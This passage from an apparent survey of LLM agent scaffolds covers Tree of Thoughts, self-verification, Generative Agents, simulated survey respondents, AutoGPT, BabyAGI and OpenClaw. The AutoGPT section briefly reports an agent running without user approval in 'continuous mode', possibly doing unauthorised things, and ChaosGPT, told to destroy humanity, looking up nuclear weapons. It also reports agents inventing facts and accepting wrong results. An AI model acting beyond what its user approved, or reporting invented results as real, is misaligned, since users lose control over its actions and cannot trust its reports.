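| Answer only, with up to 10 revisions | 27% |
| Answer only, best of 100 | 33% |
| Chain-of-thought, best of 100 | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates | 74% |

The headline rise from 4% to 74% compares a single attempt with a long search. Tree of Thoughts generated about 5,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per puzzle, while a hundred chain-of-thought answers took about 6,700, so it is fairer to compare its 74% with their 49%. Even that comparison slightly favors chain of thought, because "best of 100", like pass@k, counts a puzzle as solved if any one answer is right. Picking out that answer takes a reliable checker, whereas the tree search relied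 on the model's own ratings.

With the weaker GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts solved only 19% of games. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose steps and GPT-3.5 rate them, the success rate was 64%. With the roles reversed, it was 31%. Good proposals therefore mattered more than good ratings in this game.

The search needs many model calls. Keeping five candidates takes 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 requests for next steps, and every suggestion then needs three ratings. If each request produced eight suggestions, that would mean 264 ratings for one puzzle. Yao and colleagues put the cost at $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for a hundred chain-of-thought answers. (Their token counts would imply a lower price for the tree search, so one of the figures may be wrong.)

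Later designs need less computation. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) puts examples of a whole search into a single prompt, so that the model carries out the search in its answer. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% on the game with 15,300 tokens, counting the better of two runs. Tree of Thoughts used more tokens in the same paper's tests.

### Creative writing and crosswords

For the writing task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. With Tree of Thoughts, it wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 also scored the results for coherence, giving them an average of 7.56 out of 10, against 6.93 for chain-of-thought prompting. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the paper's own authors preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage in 41 and the chain-of-thought passage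 in 21, and found the other 38 about equal.

GPT-4 did just as well with a much simpler method. It wrote a passage directly and then revised it up to five times, for an average score of 7.67. The writing result therefore shows that extra work on a draft helps, but not that tree search is necessary.

The crosswords are stronger evidence for search. Yao and colleagues tested 20 five-by-five puzzles, using a depth-first search of up to 100 steps. Tree of Thoughts got 60% of the words right and completed 4 of the 20 puzzles. Chain-of-thought prompting got 15.6% of the words right and completed 1% of the puzzles on average. Without backtracking, the tree search got 20% of the words right.

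The crosswords also exposed the weakness of the ratings. The search visited complete solutions to seven puzzles but submitted only four. GPT-4 sometimes abandoned a correct grid because it didn't recognise an unusual word, such as "agend", which it took for a misspelling of "agenda". When the search wasn't allowed to abandon branches, it found three solutions it had missed before but did worse overall.

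### How far the result travels

Yao and colleagues picked these tasks because they were hard for GPT-4 without search. They found little benefit on more ordinary questions. Tree of Thoughts correctly answered 90 of 100 school maths problems and 83 of 100 general knowledge questions, compared with 86 and 82 for chain-of-thought prompting. They recommended Tree of Thoughts only for tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting does poorly.

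The Game of 24 is also an unusually convenient task for a tree. Every solution has exactly three steps, and the designers built that structure into the scaffold by hand. An ordinary program can simply try everything. Four numbers form 6 pairs, and each pair has at most 6 different results, so there are at most

$$(6 \times 6) \times (3 \times 6) \times (1 \times 6) = 3{,}888$$

ways to finish a puzzle. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?*, ran a plain depth-first search without a language model on 100 puzzles from the same part of the list. It solved all of them, in 1,623 steps on average. They also built a hybrid in which GPT-4o-mini guided a systematic search, and this solved all 100 in about 40 steps. But a step that needs a language model costs far more than a step of arithmetic, so for this game the plain program is still the better tool.

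Yao and colleagues acknowledged that specialised programs can also solve crosswords. They wanted to find out how far a general model could guide its own search, since many problems are too loosely defined for an ordinary program. That is a reasonable aim, but the evidence has to come from such problems, and only one of their three tasks, the writing task, was of that kind.

Other researchers' results on the game vary widely. In *MDToC* (2025), Tree of Thoughts solved 88% of puzzles with GPT-4o. In *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) got 62% with the same model, at about $60 per 100 puzzles. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 solved only 41% of 100 random puzzles, which should have been easier than the original ones. In *Chain or tree?* (2025), Tree of Thoughts solved 36% of 100 random puzzles and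 chain-of-thought prompting solved 28%. Tree of Thoughts beat chain-of-thought prompting in each direct comparison that used a large model, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the model and the implementation.

The advantage often disappeared on other tasks. Parashar and colleagues tested eleven tasks, including Blocksworld, where the model has to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4o scored 12.4% on it with Tree of Thoughts and 41.5% with a vote among five chain-of-thought answers. On logic problems, Tree of Thoughts reduced GPT-4o's score from 91.8% to 32.8%. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, Tree of Thoughts used 36 million tokens on the Game of 24 and solved 1% of the puzzles, while chain-of-thought prompting used 8,000 tokens and solved 6%.

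Tree search is also limited for agents that act in the world, because they can't always return to an earlier state as a search over written thoughts can. In WebShop, for example, an agent can't go back after clicking "Buy".

### Whether models can judge their own work

Tree search depends on accurate ratings. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of its own complete answers on the same 100 puzzles. GPT-4 proposed an answer, checked it, and tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. This lowered its success rate from 5% to 3%. When an ordinary program did the checking instead, the rate rose to between 36% and 38%. Most of that gain came from having more guesses, since 25 independent attempts with a reliable checker and no feedback solved 42%.

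In a separate test, GPT-4 judged 87% of proposed answers correctly, accepting 10.4% of the wrong answers and rejecting 20.7% of the right ones. Suppose it checks 100 of its own answers and 5 are right. At those rates it would accept about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so most of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The actual loop did even worse, perhaps because the model's own mistakes are harder for it to spot or because bad criticism misled it.

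Self-checking did help on Blocksworld, where it raised GPT-4's success rate from 40% to 55%, but a reliable checker raised the rate to as much as 87%.

This is a serious problem for methods that depend on a model's final verdict, but less so for Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24. The tree search only has to rank partial solutions, and because it keeps five of them, it can still succeed after a few bad ratings. Rating also becomes easier as the search goes on, because two remaining numbers have at most six possible results. That may be why replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the judge lowered the success rate by only 10 points. A reliable final check still helps. When Lin and colleagues added one to their version of Tree of Thoughts, the average success rate across three models rose from 54% to 79%.

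Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how accurate the judge has to be for tree search to help. Their agents wrote database queries and short programs for maths problems, using a simulated judge with adjustable accuracy. They compared tree search with writing five complete answers and picking the one the judge rated highest. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than this simpler method. It needed about 90% accuracy to do clearly better, and it took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

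GPT-4 Turbo judged the maths programs with 93.8% accuracy but the database queries with only about 76%. Showing the judges the results of running the code made them more accurate, but tree search still improved results very little in full tests. The 90% threshold may not apply to other tasks or to stronger models. Chen and colleagues also used a different kind of tree search, which completes each partial solution before rating it, because the models had struggled to rate unfinished ones.

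### Search inside reasoning models

Reasoning models learn in training to try alternatives and backtrack within a single long answer, so they do much of what Tree of Thoughts did with an external scaffold. By early 2025, they could match it on the Game of 24 with an ordinary prompt.

| Model | Method | Puzzles solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chain-of-thought | 14% | Parashar and colleagues |
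| GPT-4o | Tree of Thoughts | 62% | Parashar and colleagues |
| o1 | Ordinary prompt | 73% | Parashar and colleagues |
| o1-mini | Ordinary prompt | 77% | Parashar and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Ordinary prompt | 62% | Lin and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompt with search instructions | 70% | Lin and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 puzzles | Ordinary prompt | 85% | Lin and colleagues |
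| DeepSeek-R1, 20 puzzles | Prompt with search instructions | 95% | Lin and colleagues |

Spelling out a search strategy in the prompt seemed to help a little, though for DeepSeek-R1 the difference is only two puzzles.

Rahman and Mishra (June 2025) got lower scores in *A Fragile Number Sense*: 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% for OpenAI's o3 and 47% for DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models 25 puzzles in one prompt and banned code. The most common mistake was to declare a puzzle unsolvable, and a model that did this once became more likely to do it again. The scores therefore partly reflect how well the models kept going through a long list. Allowing code would avoid the problem, since the model could write the exhaustive search itself.

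A tree can still help a smaller reasoning model. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, tested the open model Qwen3 14B on Blocksworld. With its reasoning mode on, the model solved 23 of 50 problems by itself and 47 with depth-first tree search. The comparison probably overstates the tree's benefit, because they describe limiting its problems to those with plans of at most eight steps and mention no such limit for the model alone. The tree search used 330,000 tokens per problem. Having the model discard states that resembled earlier ones cut this to 18,000, but the search then solved only 42 problems.

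The results also depended heavily on the prompt. With reasoning mode off, the tree search solved no problems until Hamm and Ajanovic reworded the prompt and added an example of the difference between picking up a block and unstacking it. Without a tree, GPT-5 solved every Blocksworld problem they gave it.

Extra attempts can still improve a strong model's results. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), choosing the model's most common answer across many attempts raised its score on a mathematics competition from 79.8% to 86.7%. The paper suggests that tree search could also complement long reasoning, but the measured gain came from voting.

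Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the answer, as in mathematics or code with tests. Studies in those areas often report gains of 10 to 40%, but they compare tree search with a single greedily decoded answer, which is a weak baseline. Developers also train models on good solutions found by tree search, so that later models can reach such solutions without it.

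## Generative Agents: a simulated town

A simulated person who lives in a town for days soon has more memories than a model can usefully read at once, whereas the whole record of an ALFWorld game fits in the prompt. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a scaffold that selects which memories to give the model. They demonstrated it in Smallville, a town of 25 residents in the style of the computer game The Sims. A paragraph of text described each resident's job and relationships, and an unmodified GPT-3.5 model generated what the residents did and said. Park and colleagues point out that saying the agents do things or go places is only shorthand.

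### Memory and retrieval

The scaffold keeps a list for each agent, called the memory stream. Each entry is a short text, such as "The refrigerator is empty", with the time of its creation and of its last retrieval. When the agent has to act or speak, the scaffold scores every entry on three things:

- **Recency** is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the entry.
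- **Importance** is the model's own rating, from 1 for something like brushing teeth to 10 for something like a break-up. The model gives it once, when the entry is created.
- **Relevance** is the similarity between the entry and the current situation. The scaffold converts both texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and compares the lists.

It then rescales each of the three so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them with equal weight:

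$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}.$$

The prompt includes as many of the highest-scoring entries as fit. The following example uses invented numbers. Isabella, who works at the café, is considering who could help with a party.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria offered to help decorate | 20 | 0.905 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.49 + 0.50 + 1.00 | 1.99 |
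| The refrigerator is empty | 5 | 0.975 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.89 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Isabella is setting out pastries | 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Isabella's sister is in hospital | 40 | 0.818 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for two entries, it includes Maria's offer and the empty refrigerator. Rescaling stretches the recency scores from a range of 0.82 to 1.00 to a range of 0 to 1, so recency affects the ranking more than the slow decay suggests. Retrieving an entry also restarts its recency decay, which makes it more likely to be retrieved again.

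### Reflection and planning

Observations alone led to shallow answers. When Park and colleagues asked the agent Klaus which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The scaffold therefore has the model draw conclusions from time to time, which Park and colleagues call reflection:

1. The scaffold adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150. This happened two or three times a day.
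2. It shows the model the 100 latest entries and asks for three questions they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about.
3. It retrieves memories for each question and asks the model for insights, with the numbers of the entries that support each one.
4. It stores the insights as new memories, for example that Klaus is dedicated to his research.

With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who also did research. Later reflections can build on earlier ones. A wrong conclusion would enter the memory stream like any other and could then influence later reflections.

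Planning keeps an agent's behaviour consistent over time. When the prompt asked only what the agent Klaus should do at that moment, the model had him eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. To avoid this, the scaffold first prompts the model for a plan of the day in five to eight parts, based on summaries of the agent and of its previous day. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) explains that the summary of the agent comes from three searches of its memories, for its core characteristics, its current occupation and its feelings about its recent progress in life.

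The model then breaks the plan into hours, and the hours into chunks of 5 to 15 minutes. For Eddy, a music student, an afternoon of composing came to include a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. Plans go into the memory stream too, and they can change. At each step, the scaffold prompts the model with what the agent can see, to determine whether the agent should react. When Eddy's father John saw him walking in the garden, the model's output was that John should ask about the composition. The scaffold then rewrote the rest of John's plan and generated the conversation one line at a time.

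### The interview study

After two simulated days, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents with 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflection. One question was what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning. They then recruited 100 people online. Each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its memories, and ranked five answers to each of five questions by how believable they were. Four answers came from versions of the scaffold, and the fifth from a crowd worker who had watched the same replay and answered in character.

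| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowd worker | 22.95 |
| Without any stored memories | 21.21 |

The ratings come from TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of multiplayer games. With TrueSkill's default settings, these ratings would mean that the full scaffold's answer beat the one without reflection about 69% of the time, and the one without any memories about 93% of the time. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two.

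Park and colleagues describe the gap between the full scaffold and the version without memories as eight standard deviations. These are TrueSkill standard deviations, which measure uncertainty about each rating and shrink as more people vote, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the answers were.

The crowd workers are a weak human baseline, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They were not experts, and four of the 25 sets of answers were so poor that other workers redid them. The comparison between versions is more informative, but every version answered questions about a life generated by the full scaffold. The study therefore shows that access to reflections and plans improved interview answers, but not how an agent would have behaved without them. Park and colleagues expected the differences to be larger in that case.

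### Two days in Smallville

The other evaluation followed the town as a whole. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about the Valentine's Day party she wanted to hold. Two days later, 8 of the 25 agents knew about the candidacy and 13 knew about the party. Park and colleagues looked for the conversation in which each of these agents had heard the news, and found that none had made it up. The share of agents who knew each other also rose, from 17% to 74% of the 300 possible pairs.

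Isabella invited guests and decorated the café with help from Maria, who asked Klaus to come with her. Five of the twelve invited agents turned up. Of the other seven, three said they had conflicting commitments, such as preparing for an art show, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go.

The demonstration was impressive because the designers had supplied only Isabella's intention to hold the party and Maria's crush on Klaus. However, they report only one run, and they didn't do a comparison run with reflection or planning turned off. We therefore can't tell how much the scaffold's design contributed to the spread of news, or how often five guests would come. Repeating the run would have been expensive, since two days in Smallville took several days to simulate and cost thousands of dollars.

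Park and colleagues also list the agents' mistakes:

- **Missed memories.** Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom remembered what he was going to discuss at the party but was not sure there was a party.
- **Embellishment.** Isabella added that Sam would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*.
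- **Odd choices of place.** As agents learned about more places, some started having lunch in the bar. Others entered shops after closing time or walked into an occupied bathroom meant for one person.
- **Over-politeness.** Mei ended chats with her husband by telling him it had been good talking to him. Isabella rarely turned down other agents' ideas for her party, and eventually said that she was very interested in literature.

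Park and colleagues thought calling the bathroom a "one-person bathroom" would probably fix that problem. They attributed the politeness to the model's training to follow instructions, so changing the scaffold may not fix it. Better retrieval would help with missed memories, but a model can also copy a retrieved memory too closely when the situation has changed.

### Believability and prediction

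The interview study measured believability, which is what animators and game designers want from a character. Isabella is not based on a real person, so there is no correct answer to what she would do next. Predictive validity is how closely a simulation matches what real people say or do, so testing it requires real people to compare with.

A simulation can be believable without being accurate. An invented detail may sound natural to someone who doesn't check it. A town of believable voters could elect a mayor whom real voters would reject, if the model made too many of them agree. Park and colleagues recommended generative agents for trying out ideas early in a design process, but never as a substitute for real people.

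Several of the same researchers later tested directly how well agents predict real people's responses. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, the researchers had them repeat everything except the interview to measure how consistent their answers were.

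The first version of the study used GPT-4o with a scaffold based on Smallville's. The model wrote reflections on each participant in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. In that version's best-known result, as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) puts it, the agents reproduced survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. A 2026 revision used Claude Opus 5.5, dropped the reflections, and put the participant's information and up to four questions into one prompt.

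| Method | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

A figure like 85% is easy to misread because a simple baseline also scores high. By the same calculation, the interview simulations in the revised study score 69.4/79.5, or 87%. Giving everyone the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, scores 59.3/79.5, or 75%. The interviews add information, but most of the 87% can be reached without them.

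The revision also raises doubts about how much the scaffold mattered. Opus 5.5 with a plain prompt was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate on the survey than GPT-4o with reflections. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reflections, but it shows that they weren't necessary for good results. An average transcript has only about 6,500 words of answers, so there was no need for the memory selection used in Smallville.

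Interviews didn't help predict behaviour in the economic games. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The simulations also exaggerated the effects in the experiments, typically by a factor of 4.9 even with the fullest information. They did rank the five effects roughly correctly, but five is a small number. (Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and two others have financial interests in the field. The study's design and data collection came first.)

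### Evidence for and against simulated populations

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in total. Accuracy measured how close the predictions were to the person's answers, and correlation measured how well they captured differences between people.

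| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographic facts. They improved the correlation, but it stayed low, and newer models didn't raise it above 0.232.

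Peng and colleagues note that the interview study had reported a much higher correlation, but had calculated it differently, across questions for each participant. A model can score well on that measure just by predicting popular answers, whereas Peng and colleagues' measure requires it to predict how participants differ from one another.

The choice of questions probably explains some of the disagreement too. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues asked about less familiar matters, such as hiring algorithms. They also found signs that the model was recalling published research. Its simulated people tended to stick with a preselected option in a classic experiment, as real people do, but not in a newly designed one.

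Predicting the average result of an experiment may be easier than predicting how individuals will respond. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 economics experiments with 78% accuracy, though accuracy was lower for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the studies were unpublished, so recall can't explain all of GPT-4's accuracy.

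Training also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On new studies, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the original model's.

Opinion polls are a harder test because the percentages have to be right. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center concluded that simulated respondents do a poor job of estimating public opinion, especially for groups such as Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same report, adds that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

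The accuracy of simulated respondents depends heavily on the subject of the poll. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The report comes from Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in human respondents, but its findings agree with Pew's.

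These studies test separate individuals answering questions, while Smallville's most striking results came from agents influencing each other. Researchers have already simulated larger societies, and *Conditional Endorsement* mentions a simulation of universal basic income with more than 10,000 agents. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) questions whether conventions that emerge among such agents reflect real social dynamics or just patterns in the model's training data, and recommends using simulations only where researchers can demonstrate their validity. Validating a simulated town would mean comparing how news spreads there with how it spreads among real people, which Park and colleagues' 2023 study did not attempt.

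## AutoGPT and its successors: public trials

Researchers tested ReAct, Tree of Thoughts and Generative Agents on tasks they had chosen. AutoGPT let anyone with a paid OpenAI account try a prompted agent on a goal of their own. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. It soon became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

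### One step of AutoGPT

The user entered a name and role for the agent and up to five goals. The scaffold put these into the prompt, along with the commands the agent could use, such as searching the web or saving a file. The model had to answer in a fixed five-part format. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) includes an example from tests on WebShop. The goal was to buy a pink two-pack of hair towels for under 20 dollars, and a search had just returned a page of products. The prompt also contained a suggestion from another program to go back to the search page.

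| Part of the answer | What GPT-4 wrote, in short |
|---|---|
| Thoughts | Found a matching item for less than $20 |
| Reasoning | The first item fits the description and costs $4.99 |
| Plan | Click on the item, review the details, buy it |
| Criticism | No need to go back to the search, since the item is here |
| Command | Click on the first item |

AutoGPT's loop was essentially the same as ReAct's, except that the model had to write all four kinds of thought before every action. The user also supplied only a goal, so the model had to come up with the subtasks itself.

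The criticism was supposed to catch mistakes, but the same model wrote it in the same answer. In another printed step, the goal was a storage box measuring 60 × 40 × 40 cm. The model wrote that a product matched the size, although the product's title was cut off after "40x40x", and it entered "N/A" as the criticism.

The instructions released with Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* in April 2023 describe a long-term memory, stored in a file or database, from which the scaffold could load only the relevant entries. By default, the user approved each command and could type feedback. A "continuous mode" removed this check, but the instructions advised against using it because the agent might run forever or do things the user would not have authorised.

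### BabyAGI's task queue

Nakajima, in *BabyAGI*, published a related design at about the same time. It was only 140 lines long, 35 of them comments or blank lines. Whereas AutoGPT chose one command after another, BabyAGI worked through a list of tasks. Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, describes a cycle that works roughly like this:

1. The scaffold takes the first task on the list and has the model carry it out.
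2. It stores the result in a database that it can search by meaning.
3. It shows the model the result and asks for new tasks that would help reach the goal.
4. It has the model put the list in order of priority, and starts again.

The cycle stops when the list is empty or another stopping condition is met. If each finished task leads to more than one new task, the list never empties. Nakajima warned that running the script continuously could make many paid model calls. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* reported that such agents could do little beyond making lists, though some users said they had got BabyAGI to write code.

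### What people showed and what they found

Richards announced a demonstration video of AutoGPT with the words "You can now give the AI whatever task you like!", and Soter reprinted the quote in a newsletter. Users then shared their own runs. One user had the agent research headphones and summarize the best ones, and another had it collect recent news and outline a podcast. The most famous run was ChaosGPT, which a user told to destroy humanity. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted insults about people on Twitter. These runs showed that AutoGPT's loop could keep going and produce documents, but they did not show whether the headphone advice was good.

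Reporters who tried AutoGPT were less impressed. Will Knight of *Wired* asked it for a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the right one. Avram Piltch of *Tom's Hardware* thought it might be too autonomous to be useful, because it didn't ask what the user wanted. Other early accounts described endless loops, invented facts and high bills. Significant Gravitas had warned that the program was an experiment and might do badly on complex business tasks, and had asked anyone who got good results to share them.

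People had reason to post striking results from AutoGPT, and reporters could also get a good story from an agent that got stuck. Hardly anyone published all their runs, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how often AutoGPT succeeded. They are better evidence of how it failed, since people working on different tasks described the same kinds of failure.

### Why the agent failed

The cheaper version of GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens at once, so the record of a long run soon stopped fitting in the prompt. If the scaffold left out the entry showing that a subtask was finished, the model could loop back and start it again. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also blamed the limited context window for AutoGPT going off course.

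Limited memory can't fully explain this repetition, though. The action-only agent in Yao and colleagues' knife game repeated the same six commands even though the entire game was in its prompt. A model that has learned to continue text may also continue a repetitive pattern, and a larger context window would not prevent that.

A model can invent a plausible fact, such as an email address that it never found. Once this is in the record, it looks much like a real search result, and later steps may build on it. The user can object in an ordinary chat, but nobody is checking in continuous mode. The model's criticism of its own work is weak protection, given that GPT-4 did worse on the Game of 24 when Stechly and colleagues had it check its own answers.

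AutoGPT could misread a goal that left out details, such as a request for the best laptop with no budget or purpose. Its format called for a command at every step, which encouraged the model to guess the missing details rather than ask for them. Users could correct it between steps, but only if they noticed the wrong guess.

**Cost.** GPT-4 then cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. A step with a 4,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer would therefore cost

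$$4 \times \$0.03 + 0.5 \times \$0.06 = \$0.15,$$

and fifty such steps would cost $7.50. Steps in a loop cost as much as useful ones.

### The first systematic test

In June 2023, Yang and colleagues ran AutoGPT on the first 50 WebShop instructions and on ALFWorld's 134 unseen games. They compared it with agents trained to imitate recorded solutions.

| Agent | WebShop success rate | WebShop task score | ALFWorld success rate |
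|---|---|---|---|
| Trained imitator | 22.7% | 57.7 | 30.6% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 46.1 | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0% | 47.6 | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 43.8 | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0 | 0% |

On WebShop, AutoGPT with GPT-4 at best matched the imitator. Its 24% success rate comes from 12 correct purchases in a single run of 50 instructions, less than one purchase more than the imitator's average. With so few instructions, the true rate could easily be between about 14% and 37%. The imitator had a higher task score because it always bought something, whereas AutoGPT did so in only 34 of the 50 cases. AutoGPT was also limited to 20 steps, while the imitator was allowed 100.

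The ALFWorld result is more convincing. AutoGPT with GPT-4 solved 65 games, compared with 41 for the imitator, although the imitator again had fewer steps (35 rather than 50). Results depended heavily on the model. With Claude, the agent finished 79% of its games before running out of steps, but reached the goal in only about one in ten of those. Vicuna scored zero on both benchmarks because it couldn't produce answers in the required format.

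These results also depended on exemplars. The models performed poorly when Yang and colleagues gave them only written instructions for each tool, and much better with one to three exemplars added, though the paper gives no figures for the difference. The exemplars showed only how to use the tools, and Yang and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 and Claude did so badly because they had no example of a whole game being solved. These models struggled, for example, to work out how to heat a mug. ReAct, whose prompts contained complete solutions, averaged 57% on the same games with PaLM, an older model than GPT-4. The scaffolds differed in other ways too, so the exemplars may explain only part of that gap.

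Yang and colleagues also tried adding the imitator's suggested next action to the prompt. On WebShop, one suggestion raised GPT-4's success rate to 30%, and five raised it to 32%. On ALFWorld, where the imitator often repeated itself, GPT-4 ignored most suggestions and improved slightly, to 51.5%. GPT-3.5 often followed them and got stuck repeating actions, and its success rate fell from 7.5% to 3%. Bad text in the prompt therefore easily misleads a weaker model, which is a serious problem in a loop that keeps feeding the model its own output.

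Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had potential for practical use. That conclusion seems generous for WebShop, where about two-thirds of the purchases AutoGPT made with GPT-4 were wrong. Both benchmarks were also narrower than the goals people were giving AutoGPT at home.

### What became of the two projects

Significant Gravitas raised $12 million in October 2023 and broadened AutoGPT. A later version of the project's instructions, Significant Gravitas' *AutoGPT*, presents it as a toolkit for building and testing agents and names a different agent, evo.ninja, as the best on the project's own leaderboard. The project has since become a platform for building and running agents, and Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT* records about 178,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to likes. BabyAGI's original script is no longer in development. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* concludes that the script didn't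 solve real problems well but taught thousands of developers the basic design.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, came closest to matching AutoGPT's sudden fame in early 2026. According to Binns (2026), Peter Steinberger built it as a "weekend project" and released it in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. By early March 2026 it had 247,000 GitHub stars.

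*Agent loop*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, describes how OpenClaw handles an incoming message. The scaffold builds a prompt from its standard instructions, background files and the conversation so far, then goes through the same round of tool calls as Codex. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls this stage "the ReAct loop".

Much of the scaffold, the program around the model, deals with problems that AutoGPT's users would recognise. It shortens long records and checks the format of each tool request before running it. If a tool has failed and the run ends without an answer, the scaffold prompts the model for one and instructs it to report the failure rather than claim success.

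OpenClaw also comes with "skills", which are folders of written instructions for particular jobs. It can start work without a message, too. *Autonomous Agent Systems* describes a "heartbeat", in which the scaffold wakes the agent at regular intervals and gives it a checklist, so it can act if something needs doing.

### What people use it for, and how often it works

*Agents Unleashed* lists managing calendars, summarising emails and sending reminders as typical uses. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about office work. It draws on 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used OpenClaw with tools. They asked it to create files, fix code, answer questions about data, run commands and build small projects. Lv and colleagues rebuilt 281 of these requests as tasks that a program could check, and ran 14 models on them three times each.

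Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average success rate of 65.8%, and it solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. A full run cost $46.54, or about 17 cents per task. This is far better than AutoGPT's record, although the tasks are different. The employees' own success rate was not quite the same, because Lv and colleagues rewrote vague requests as complete instructions, which made the tasks easier, while the agent had no user to correct it, which made them harder. They also dropped tasks that depended on private services or matters of taste. The models date from spring 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

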